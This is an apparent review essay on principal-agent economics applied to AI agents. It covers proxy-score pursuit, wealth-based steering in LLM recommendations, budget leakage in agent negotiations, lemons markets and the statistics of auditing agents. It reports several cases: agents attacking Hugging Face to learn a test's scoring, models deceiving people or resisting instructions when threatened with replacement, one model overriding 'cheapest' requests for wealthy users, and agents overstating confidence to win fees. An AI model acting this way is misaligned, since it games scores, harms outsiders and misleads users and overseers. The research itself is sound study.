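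A shared risk has the opposite effect. Pinter assumes that more diversion makes the shared loss more likely, and that the loss reduces profits but not the proxy score, which an agent keeps once it has passed its test. With an even chance of losing half of all income, *m* falls to 0.75, and the agent in the example diverts three units if useful work is still worth 4. The extra diversion raises the risk further, so the same economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

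As an example of harm to other firms, Pinter cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Attacking another company for that reason is close to pursuing a proxy score.

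In the basic model, each agent assumes it cannot affect wages or the common risk. Pinter also considers a single controller that directs the agents of many firms and accounts for its own effect on the economy. This controller has a new reason to divert capacity, because diversion lowers the wages its firms pay, and a new reason to hold back, because diversion makes a loss to its own firms more likely. Putting more firms under one controller can therefore raise or lower diversion, depending on which effect is stronger. Separate copies of one model do not count as such a controller unless something coordinates their choices.

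Pinter had no measurements for estimating the size of these effects and instead asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central answers imply a single outcome with fairly little diversion, to which the shared risk adds little. Losses are much larger under their more pessimistic scenarios. Pinter describes the exercise as exploratory, and its results rest on AI models' guesses about AI agents. The paper is better evidence that prices and shared risks can have opposite effects than that the risk is low.

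### Does the principal-agent model fit AI at all?

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that two conditions are enough to create a principal-agent problem: the agent knows things that the principal does not, and their goals conflict. They write mainly about systems in which one AI agent hands out tasks to others, but include people who delegate to AI. The first condition holds because an agent reads material that its principal has not seen, and nobody can easily interpret the billions of numbers inside the model. As evidence for the second, they cite experiments in which models deceived people or worked against instructions, often when the researchers had given them a conflicting goal or threatened to replace them.

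In one example of incentive pay, a gold miner is offered a $100 bonus for finding gold. He works harder, and his employer's expected profit rises from $1,000 to about $1,433. Applying this to an AI agent requires a reward that the agent would work for and that the principal can withhold. The usual suggestion is extra computing power, but an agent that stops running when its task ends has no obvious use for it.

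A more serious doubt is that most of the economic models assume the principal knows every action the agent might take and just cannot see which one he took. Much of the worry about AI concerns actions that nobody thought to list, such as the boat's circling for points. Economists have built a few models in which the principal is unaware of some actions, but the results tend to follow directly from what the modeller assumes she has missed. Economists cannot use these models to find out whether a real provider has overlooked something. Very few models have an agent who reasons better than the principal, as AI already does on many of the tasks people give it.

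The formulas' results also depend heavily on details, such as whether the two neighbours who shared an estate agent could see each other's sale prices, so a model of miners or managers is little help in estimating the agency cost of an AI agent. Agency cost also excludes harm to outsiders, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

Hadfield and Koh think that economists have much to offer, but reject simply relabelling the people in existing economic models as AI agents. Too little is known about whether AI systems have stable preferences and beliefs, and findings about one generation of AI systems may not apply to the next. Small differences from human behaviour could also grow when many agents deal with one another.

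The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they use the theory for different purposes. Rauba and colleagues mostly use it to find where a system may fail, by asking who knows what and whose goals differ, and this does not require an agent that wants money. The doubts apply mainly to predictions of how large the loss will be and to remedies that rely on pay. The theory still applies in its ordinary form between a user and a provider, because a company responds to revenue, lawsuits and the loss of customers. The company can also change the training of every copy of the agent at once.

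## What the agent knows and what the user cannot see

In the standard principal-agent model, an estate agent knows his own ability and effort and the homeowner does not. The model leaves out what he knows about her, because it assumes she simply wants a high price. In practice, that knowledge can matter a good deal. An agent who learns that the owner is getting divorced and has to move by June can guess that she would take a low offer. If he wants a quick commission, he can advise her to take one.

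People may tell an AI agent much more than they would tell an estate agent. To plan a trip or compare insurance plans, it may read the user's email, calendar, bank records and past purchases, and it can infer things from them that she never stated. She has to share some of this information, since an agent that knows nothing about her cannot choose well for her. But if training gave the agent a slightly wrong goal, the same information can help it pursue that goal. She also cannot see how thoroughly it searched, or why it ranked one flight above another.

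A user who asks for a flight sees only the list of flights she receives. A provider that keeps records of conversations can compare the lists that thousands of people received for the same request, and learn which customers pay more or accept the first suggestion. Privacy settings and contracts may limit what it does with those records. Some faults in an agent are visible only through this comparison, which a user cannot make from her own account.

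### Dearer recommendations for richer users

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, made such a comparison with invented users. They ran 325,000 trials on 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. In each trial, a model acted as a personal assistant, searched one of three fixed catalogues and recommended five items. The catalogues held 200 flights from Denver to Chicago ($91 to $883), 200 health insurance plans ($85 to $1,350 a month) and 200 doctoral programmes in computer science, which cost up to $61,000 a year or paid the student up to $20,000.

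There were 32 users, all called Alex. Each was either well or badly placed in five respects: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The 32 covered every combination, so each of the 16 users with high wealth had a counterpart with money troubles who was the same in the other four respects. Both made the same requests of the same catalogue. The researchers then calculated

gap = average price recommended to wealthy users − average price recommended to poor users

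A model that ignored the users' finances would have a gap close to zero. When the models could look up all five facts about a user, eight of the 13 recommended more expensive items to wealthy users in every category with reliable data, by margins too large to put down to chance. Seven of the models show the range:

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
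| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | No reliable figure |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

One figure is missing because Gemini 2.5 Flash often recommended programmes that were not in the catalogue. The gap persisted in more capable models. Within the GPT-5 family, the flight gap grew from $13 for the smallest model to $74 for the middle one and $107 for the largest, though it was a little lower for the newer GPT-5.5.

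For flights and insurance, most of the gap came from the models recommending more expensive options to wealthy users. Compared with recommendations made without any information about the user, flights recommended to wealthy users cost $85 more on average, and those recommended to poor users cost $51 less. For insurance, the averages were $172 more and $14 less. For doctoral programmes, the larger change was towards cheaper programmes for poor users.

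In the sponsorship experiments described earlier, a business had asked the model to favour certain products. Here nobody had asked for this, and no seller or provider stood to gain. Priyanshu and colleagues call the pattern "adversarial delegation", although they do not assume that the models have intentions. The models may have learned from human writing that rich people buy better seats, but the study did not test what caused the pattern.

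Knowing about the user's money does not make the habit unavoidable either. Consulting the profile was optional, but most models looked up the user's finances in more than 90 per cent of trials. GPT-5-nano did so in 87 per cent, yet it recommended much the same flights to everyone. Qwen3.5-2B also had a small gap, but it looked up the finances in only 30 per cent of trials, so it often had no financial information to act on.

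### Blocking the data

To test whether withholding data would stop an agent from steering people by their wealth, the researchers hid one field of the user's profile at a time. Hiding the finances field reduced the flight gaps to between −$11 and $17. Hiding any of the other four left most of the gap and sometimes widened it. When GPT-5.5 could not see the user's job, its insurance gap rose by 40 per cent, from $122 to $171 a month. The gap rose from $217 to $246 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from $284 to $317 for Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers suspect that the models gave more weight to the financial information that remained.

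The study does not show that hiding a bank balance is enough to protect a real person, because its design made finances unrelated to job and neighbourhood. Once the finances field was closed, the model could not infer from the rest of the profile which users were wealthy. The measured gap therefore had to fall to about zero, even if the model had begun to steer people by their jobs instead. Outside the experiment, someone who sits on a company's board and lives among $2 million houses is probably rich, and an agent could work that out. Priyanshu and colleagues expect agents to make such inferences, and argue that limits must cover what an agent does with data as well as what it can read. That seems right, but their test of closed fields could not show that such limits are needed.

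They also replaced the profile with an inbox of ten emails, two for each of the five respects. The subject lines were the same for rich and poor users. An email headed "Your Annual Tax Filing", for instance, reported capital gains of $847,000 for rich users and wages of $31,400 for poor ones. When the models could read only the subject lines, no model's gap differed reliably from zero. When they could open all ten emails, the flight gap was on average a third as large as with the profile.

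Limited access to the inbox could be worse than full access. When the agent could choose only two emails to read, the flight gap was $248 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $175 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with $59 and $91 when it had the whole inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the two financial emails in 97 per cent of trials. With full access, the other eight emails seem to have diluted the effect of those two. A user who limits how many emails an agent reads, but lets it choose which ones, may therefore not get the protection she expects.

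### When a dearer flight is a worse one

The gaps described so far don't show that anyone was worse off. Wealthy users were offered more direct flights, better cabins and insurance plans that covered more. Many wealthy people would choose these things for themselves, and a good human assistant who knew that would book accordingly. Poor users got more options they could afford. An agent with no gap might serve both groups badly by offering everyone the same mid-priced flight. The researchers accept that a larger gap is not in itself better or worse for users.

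A request for the cheapest flight is different because the user has stated what she wants. The five cheapest flights are the same for rich and poor users, so wealth should not affect the recommendation. But when users made this request, the flights Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended cost an average of $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. This $208 difference between the two groups is the clearest evidence of harm in the study, though the paper's discussion misdescribes it as the excess over the cheapest fare. Users seldom learned from the models' responses that anything other than price had been considered.

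The study gives this result for only two other models, and their gaps were much smaller, at $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest flight gap averaged over all kinds of request, so it seems to have adjusted to the user's wealth mainly when the request left room for it, which is easier to defend as personal service. There is therefore broad evidence that agents take account of wealth, but the evidence that they seriously override a plain instruction comes from one model.

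Numerical limits worked better than verbal instructions such as "cheapest". When the user set a limit of $200, the gap was close to zero for most of the capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suggest that a model with information that the user is rich may interpret "cheapest" as cheap by her standards, while a dollar limit leaves no room for that interpretation.

No real travellers took part, each trial consisted of a single request, and every user was either rich or struggling. A real agent that remembers months of conversations might show a larger or smaller effect. Either way, the user would find it hard to notice. A wealthy woman who gets the $336 list can't see what a poorer user would have been shown for the same request, and she would need many purchases to be sure of a pattern.

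### What a shopping agent gives away

An agent that serves its user faithfully can still reveal her secrets to the other side. A seller would most like to know a buyer's willingness to pay, which is the most she would pay for the product. Suppose the user would pay up to $300 for headphones that normally cost $150, so she gains $150 by buying them at the normal price. A seller who knew her limit and could set a price just for her might ask $290, which would reduce her gain to $10.

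*When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested how much of this a seller could learn from conversation alone. A buyer's agent discussed wireless headphones with a seller's agent for up to four turns. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent had a budget between $50 and $500 and strict orders to keep it confidential. In the other half, it had only a description of its client, such as a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters" (representing a $50 limit) or an audiophile who had spent thousands on equipment (representing $500). Another model then read the conversation, without the seller's price list, and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

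With a confidential budget, the estimate rose by only 21 cents for each extra dollar in the true figure, but with a description it rose by a full dollar. The estimates were not exact (the graduate student's $50 limit came out at $88 on average), but they put all six clients in the right order.

The agents stated some of this outright. One began by saying it was a graduate student and wanted something that "won't drain my wallet". Yet when the researchers removed such clues from the finished conversations, including every mention of jobs, possessions and money, the estimate still rose by 93 cents per dollar. The agents' questions were also revealing. An agent that asks whether a better model is worth another $40 probably has a client with little money, while one that asks about lossless sound probably has a client with more.

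Alavi and Nozari call this "role coherence", because the agent's behaviour fits the person it represents. They argue that no instruction can prevent the leak, since the agent is only doing what a good representative should. They propose changes to the system around the agent, such as an intermediary that hides who the client is, and accept that these would make the service less personal. Their evidence that instructions can't work is weaker than their evidence for the leak, because it comes from editing conversations that had already taken place. An agent told beforehand to ask every client the same questions might reveal less, but it would probably also make worse choices.

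The size of the effect also calls for caution, because the researchers decided how much each imaginary client would pay, and Claude Haiku 4.5 played the buyer, the seller and the reader. The experiment therefore shows that when one copy of a model plays an audiophile, another copy can infer how much the researchers thought an audiophile would spend. Real graduate students vary in how much they care about headphones, which could make their budgets harder to infer. The seller's agent was also told to be honest and not to push expensive products, so nobody paid a higher price because of the leak. The experiment does establish that an agent can reveal a client's circumstances even when it keeps the client's budget secret.

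### Stronger and weaker bargainers

Users also know little about how good their agent is. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) looked at what happens when some people unknowingly have a weaker agent than others. The company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents based on Claude then advertised the goods, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees.

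Four versions of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants did not know that the models differed or which market's deals would be honored. It was one of the all-Opus markets. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then handed over the goods.

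For the same item, the stronger model, Opus, got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, Opus sold one person's broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The estimated price differences could be somewhat too high, because agents chose their own deals and Opus may have been better at finding good ones.

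Telling an agent to bargain hard made no reliable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they set in their interviews.

After the trading, participants saw what their agents had done in all four markets and rated the deals' fairness on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. That may well be true, but the ratings are weak evidence for it, because an average near 4 can also arise when some people think a deal is unfair to the buyer and others think it is unfair to the seller.

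Two other measures avoid that problem. People rated their satisfaction with deals that Opus had made about a fifth of a point higher on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the survey included too few people to show whether participants noticed a little or nothing at all.

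Other features of the experiment also make it a poor guide to ordinary markets. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues and spending money their employer had given them. Someone selling a used toy to a colleague may not care about $2.50. People might look harder at the price of a car, but they would have no parallel market in which to see what another agent would have got. Anthropic could measure the disadvantage because it had run the market four times and held everyone's results.

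One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent judged his taste well but didn't know he had the board, a mistake he wouldn't have made shopping for himself. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel published in September, suggests that such gaps in an agent's knowledge of its user are a bigger problem than poor bargaining. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. They also ranked ten books themselves, so the researchers could check the agents against those rankings.

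Ten books make 45 possible pairs, and the agent agreed with its owner about which book was better in 61 per cent of them, or about 27. Tossing a coin would give 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it still leaves a lot of room for swaps that the owner would not have made. According to Anthropic, the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners, and less because of how they traded. In dozens of repeat runs with other models and instructions, the choice of model again affected the bargaining more than the instructions did.

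The more a user keeps private, the less well an agent can serve her. An agent that knows little about her picks the wrong book, but one that has read all her email can use her income to steer her choices or reveal that income to a seller.

### A market for lemons

The participants in these experiments did not choose or pay for their agents. In an ordinary market people do both, and when they cannot see quality, this can lead to adverse selection, as it did among the estate agents whom owners could not tell apart. George Akerlof made this argument in 1970 with the example of used cars. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, and a bad one, or lemon, is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. If buyers could tell good cars from lemons, both kinds would sell.

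But only the owners know which cars are good. If half of them are, a buyer who cannot tell will pay at most the average value, $7,000. No owner of a good car will accept that, so only lemons are left for sale, and buyers who realise this will pay no more than $4,000. The good cars stay unsold, although each sale would have created a gain of $2,000. With these figures, good cars remain on the market only if they make up at least two thirds of the cars. When there are many grades of quality, the best cars can leave the market first, then the next best, and so on.

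A provider that spends more on computing or testing has the same problem as someone selling a good used car if buyers cannot see the difference in quality. A competitor can then charge the same price for a worse service that costs less to run, and the better provider may not cover its costs.

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied how people behave in such a market. They asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, people could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and lemons 15 per cent. Earlier studies suggested that people would be right about 55 per cent of the time on their own.

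Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons, just as a product can do well on a public test but badly in use. The policy with the highest expected accuracy depends on the number of lemons.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Pick any system | Pick one with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
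| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

Someone who is right 55 per cent of the time should use the AI systems when there are three lemons, use them only with the help of scores when there are six, and decide alone when there are nine. The participants did not know the number of lemons, but they learned after each decision whether it was right. They still adjusted too little. Without scores, they used the systems too rarely when lemons were scarce and too often when lemons were common, and their estimates of the number of lemons barely improved.

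The scores helped people choose better systems but did not change how often they used AI. In each set of ten decisions, people with scores got about 1.2 more right when there were three lemons and 0.8 more when there were six. With nine lemons, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. Another group faced nine lemons with full information, including the quality of each system's training data, which revealed the one good system. They did far better than the others, but they used AI for only 58 per cent of decisions and earned about a fifth less than they could have by always using it.

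Erlei and colleagues tested how buyers behave, which Akerlof's argument depends on. They did not test whether the market would collapse, because they fixed the price and simulated the systems, so good providers could not leave. Akerlof's buyers know how common lemons are and lower their offers accordingly, but the participants were too optimistic when lemons were common. In a real market, that optimism could slow the collapse, but it would also keep the makers of bad systems in business.

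People in the experiment found out at once whether the answer was right, but in many real tasks users do not. Someone whose agent sells her bicycle for $38 may never learn that another agent would have got $65. Economists use the term "credence good" for a service, such as car repair, whose quality the customer cannot judge even afterwards. Customers cannot learn much about such services from their own experience, however long they keep buying them.

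In another respect the experiment was harsher than real use, because the ten systems changed after every decision and none could earn a reputation. Real AI models have names, and a popular one does the same kinds of task for millions of people. Anyone who could see all these users' results would soon know how good the model was, but each user sees only her own and the provider holds the rest.

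## What it costs to check an agent that serves millions

Suppose an agent steers its users towards purchases that cost 1 per cent more than they should. A user who spends $2,000 a year on 50 purchases loses about 40 cents each time, or $20 a year. Across a million such users, the loss is $20 million a year. Each user would struggle to notice the loss even if she kept every receipt, because prices also vary for other reasons, such as sales and delivery charges.

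### How many purchases it takes

Suppose innocent variation in price has a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the fair price. If the user averages her overpayment over *n* purchases, chance moves that average by about 20/√*n* per cent (its standard error). After a year and 50 purchases, the standard error is 2.8 per cent, nearly three times the bias she is looking for.

By the usual convention, she would call the overpayment real only if it came to at least 1.96 standard errors, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing that mark (the test's power), she needs a true bias of about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. So

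1 = 2.8 × 20/√*n*, which gives *n* = 7.84 × (20/1)² = 3,136

A user who makes 50 purchases a year would take 63 years to accumulate the 3,136 needed to check her agent. After one year, her chance of flagging a dishonest agent is about 6 per cent, hardly more than the 5 per cent chance of flagging an honest one. An auditor with the pooled records of a million such users would see 50 million purchases a year and reach 3,136 in about half an hour.

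| Bias | Purchases needed | One user | A million users | Their yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 126 | 2.5 years | About a minute | $100 million |
| 1% | 3,136 | 63 years | 33 minutes | $20 million |
| 0.5% | 12,544 | 251 years | 2.2 hours | $10 million |
| 0.1% | 313,600 | 6,272 years | 2.3 days | $2 million |

These figures assume that the auditor knows the fair price of everything. If she has to estimate it from people who shop without the agent, chance affects both averages. She then needs twice as many purchases made with the agent, 6,272, and another 6,272 made without it, according to the standard formula for comparing two groups given in *Statistical primer*.

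More records do not fix a bad benchmark. If the agent's users live where prices are 1 per cent above the benchmark, the auditor will find a bias that does not exist, and more records will make her more certain of it. The purchases also need to be independent. When a thousand users buy the same kettle in one afternoon, an error in the kettle's fair price enters the records a thousand times.

Some failures are rare and serious, such as sending a payment to the wrong person. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each task, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, that means about 30,000 checks, which would cost $150,000 at $5 each. A user with 50 tasks a year would need about 600 years to make that many checks, but among a million such users the failure would occur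 about 5,000 times a year. If a checker recognises only half the failures she looks at, about 6/*p* checks are needed.

### Matched comparisons

An auditor can avoid many of the problems with benchmarks by comparing identical purchases made at the same moment. If this matching cuts the variation unrelated to bias from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, she needs only 32 comparisons to detect a 1 per cent bias.

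Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, compared human brokers by placing 85,000 simultaneous stock market orders through six accounts at five brokers. The average cost of buying and then selling, excluding commissions, ranged from 0.07 to 0.46 per cent. On a typical $8,000 trade, the gap between the best and worst accounts is about $31. Miller (2022), in *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers’ pricing of stock trades*, reports that each hundredth of a percentage point costs the brokers' customers $2.8 billion a year in total. The researchers traded with their own money and lost about $23,000. A customer sees the price she got, but to learn what another broker would have got her at that moment, she would have to place the same order with both.

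Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes an audit that pooled results from ordinary shoppers. In five tests, volunteers filled identical baskets on the grocery platform Instacart from the same store at the same time. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and basket totals differed by about 7 per cent on average. One basket in Seattle came to $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on who was shopping. In its marketing, Instacart called such changes "negligible" for a shopper.

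Instacart's software was setting prices, not acting for shoppers, but the method would work on a shopping agent too, though it is laborious. Of the 437 people who sent in data, only 193 sent records that the researchers could use. The researchers estimated that the price differences could amount to $1,200 a year for a family of four. That probably overstates what a family loses. Instacart told Fortune (2025) that it assigned the prices at random, and the researchers found no meaningful link between prices and income, age, race or gender, so a family that draws a high price one week may draw a low one the next. Instacart ended the price tests in December 2025, two weeks after the findings came out (Consumer Reports, *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*).

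### What copies make cheaper

Testing an AI agent can cost far less than testing a human broker. The provider may already have a log of what the agent read and did. An auditor can also give the same task to identical copies thousands of times, change one detail, and see what difference it makes, whereas a broker would remember the earlier trials and grow suspicious. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) points out that the same input produces the same bias across millions of interactions. One test can therefore cover everyone who uses that model in the same way.

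Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to test AI shopping agents (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025). In one test, the products were identical except that one was cheaper. When the discount was 1 per cent, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper product in more than 63 per cent of trials and GPT-4o in 25 per cent. Newer models did better, though GPT-4.1 still missed slightly cheaper products about 9 per cent of the time. A shopper could hardly detect such a small loss from her own purchases, but testers can detect it in the mock shop because they know which product the agent should choose.

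Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of a seller's wording on an agent's choices in money. They showed a model two matched products and added a sentence to one, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen it. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, the claim was worth a premium of 12.9 per cent, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones, while a bland factual sentence was worth 2 per cent. At equal prices, the model had chosen the product with either sentence nearly every time, so counting choices would have missed the difference. The premium may not be a loss to the user, since popularity can be a sign of quality.

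The audit took 113,472 trials, yet in practice it can detect only biases of about 3 per cent or more. The trials used only six pairs of products in each of two categories. Estimates for the popularity claim ranged from 10 per cent for one pair of headphones to more than 26 per cent for another. Repeating a trial averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it does not show how the model would treat an untested product.

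Testers also waste some of the advantage of being able to repeat tests easily. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for how many questions a test needs to compare two models, assuming that both answer the same ones. This pairing can make a test several times more powerful, according to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Another study cited there found that typical test procedures report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. To get the precision they report, testers would need roughly three to six times as much data. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that chance could explain a third of the gaps between neighbouring models.

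### What stays expensive

A computer can check whether the agent missed a cheaper copy of the same product more easily than whether it chose a good holiday. Testers often ask another AI model to judge. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* notes that such judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own output, and that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. Someone therefore has to compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with verdicts from people, which are the expensive part of the check.

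Personal agents are also hard to check because their choices may depend on users' emails and bank records, which an auditor cannot read without permission and can only partly imitate with invented users. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) observes that most research on AI product recommendations tests models directly, with queries that researchers wrote, rather than through the apps that consumers use. Those apps may add instructions, memory or a search tool that changes the answer.

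Models also change, and unlike a broker's habits, their behaviour can change overnight for everyone they serve. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring products in the bottom row of the page to favouring those in the top row. A seller or auditor who relied on the earlier result would have been wrong about which row had the advantage.

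Finally, an agent may behave differently in a test than in use, even without any intent to deceive. In the study by Buecheler and colleagues, rewording the request moved some of GPT-4o's premiums by up to eight percentage points. For Jev, a model that outputs a choice instead of text, the popularity claim was worth 2 per cent when the products came as ordinary text and 10.8 per cent when they came as structured data. An auditor who tested Jev only with ordinary text would have reported that it was hard to influence.

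### When checking stops

Individual users decide whether a check is worth their time, and small changes can reverse that decision. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself or give it to an AI system, with or without checking the result. In the paper's example, the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time and the worker 75 per cent, and success is worth 14 points more to her than failure. Doing the task herself therefore gains her an average of 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 points over delegating without a check, before she counts her effort.

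If we ignore checking, a worker who loses 1.3 points to the effort of doing a task does every task herself, while one who loses 1.5 points delegates them all. Neither has a reason to split the work, because if delegating one such task is worthwhile, so is delegating the rest. A slightly slower worker can therefore behave completely differently.

Now suppose that doing the task herself takes 1.5 points off her payoff, and that she can also check the AI's work. When she catches an error she redoes the task, which is worth 0.75 × 14 − 1.5 = 9 points. The AI makes errors 35 per cent of the time, so a perfect check would be worth 3.15 points. If checking takes 1 point off her payoff, it is worthwhile only if it catches at least 32 per cent of the errors. If the AI's success rate rises to 85 per cent, the check must catch 74 per cent of them, and at 90 per cent even a perfect check is worth only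 0.9 points. A sensible person can therefore stop checking as the AI improves, even if she doesn't trust it more than she should.

A choice that benefits the worker may harm her employer. In the same illustration, success is worth 26 points to the employer, who bears 30 per cent of the cost of her effort. If she delegates blindly to the AI with a 65 per cent success rate, she gains 0.1 points and her employer loses 2.15.

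The researchers also fitted the model to data on a clinician who read chest X-rays. Based on their percentages, the clinician alone got 17 of 38 cases fully right, the AI alone got 14, and the clinician with AI got 15 while spending a third less time. They infer that the clinician caught and could correct about 9 per cent of the AI's errors. That estimate depends on a one-case difference, so it illustrates the method but is weak evidence about radiologists.

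Free-riding also discourages people from checking. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that unchecked delegation can suit each person and still lower standards for everyone.

Firms do not necessarily check their agents too little. In Pinter's model of firms whose agents pursue proxy scores, owners can buy verification that makes those scores harder to earn. Without a shared risk of loss, a small coordinated cut in verification would leave the economy better off, presumably because useful AI work becomes scarcer and more valuable, which draws other firms' agents back to it. With a shared risk, verification has the added benefit of making the loss less likely. In both cases, shifting some money from AI capacity to verification helps.

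### Inspecting only some of the work

A client who pays for results has to measure them. In Sreenivas and Larson's contract model, the client pays a fixed cost for each check, and this cost doesn't change which model the hired firm chooses. The client in the earlier example, who kept $41,000, would keep $36,000 if checking cost $5,000. She would abandon the contract only if the checks cost more than she stood to gain.

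A client can save money by using a cheap signal to decide when to pay for an expensive one. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, calculated the best contract of this kind for a question-answering service whose provider could secretly use any of three OpenAI models. The cheap signal was the length of the answer, and the expensive one was a human comparison with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the client inspects only short answers and pays 47 cents for each one that beats the reference. She pays 3 cents for each long answer without inspecting it. If a winning answer is worth $2 to her, she is 14 per cent better off than under the best contract that does not adapt to the first signal.

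In one coding example, two tests provided the initial signal, and a full inspection ran eight more. When inspection takes few resources, the client inspects work that passed both initial tests. As it takes more, she inspects only work that failed both, and eventually she inspects nothing.

Random inspection seems even cheaper, but it leaves the client with no best contract. Suppose a good model costs the provider $1 more to run than a bad one and brings the client $2, while the bad one brings her nothing. She can tell them apart only through an inspection that costs her $1. If she always inspects and pays $1 when she finds the good model, she keeps nothing. If she inspects a tenth of the time and pays $10 when she finds the good model, the provider still expects $1, inspection costs her 10 cents on average, and she keeps 90 cents. With a 1 per cent chance of inspection and a payment of $100,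 she keeps 99 cents. She can always do better by inspecting less often and promising more, but the promised payments soon become absurdly large.

One remedy is to forbid paying more after an inspection than without one. The client in this example would then have to pay for nearly all the work before getting any proof, and random inspection would gain her nothing. Saig and colleagues prove that random inspection can still help in other cases under this rule. Their contracts also assume a client who can negotiate how she pays, such as a hospital group, rather than someone with a monthly subscription.

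### Auditing people who may lie

A principal may also have to check the people who make claims, as a benefits office does. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out how often to audit each kind of claim. A person who falsely makes claim *k* expects

payment for *k* − (chance of an audit) × (penalty for *k*)

Suppose people are entitled to $100, $200 or $300, and a false claim costs the claimant $500 if an audit exposes it. Someone entitled to $100 will be honest if no false claim has an expected payoff above $100. The office can achieve this by auditing slightly more than 20 per cent of the $200 claims, slightly more than 40 per cent of the $300 claims, and none of the $100 claims. Doubling the penalty halves these rates.

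When audits are costly, the office may prefer to tolerate some lies. Das and colleagues show that people then exaggerate if they are entitled to less than a threshold, the value of the best lie, and tell the truth if they are entitled to more. They also find that the office gains nothing by waiting to see the mix of claims before it sets its audit rates.

That result assumes, among other things, that no single claimant can noticeably change the mix. If one AI system prepared claims for a million people, a single update could change all of those claims at once. The penalty would also have to fall on someone who minds paying it, which means either the provider or the user, who may not have known about the exaggeration.

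### How far an agent's own confidence can replace checks

The easiest check is to ask the agent how sure it is. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines what happens when the agent gains from being given the work. A user can do a task herself and always succeed, or pay a fee to delegate it. If success is worth $100, her own effort costs $40 and the fee is $10, she should delegate only when the agent's chance of success is above 70 per cent. The agent knows whether its chance is high or low and reports one or the other. Some agents are honest, and the rest want fees. The user finds out how well an agent performs only if she delegates.

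Honest reporting by all agents cannot last in this game. If users believed every report, they would blame any failure after a confident report on bad luck. An agent could then claim confidence it lacked, earn a fee, and face no penalty.

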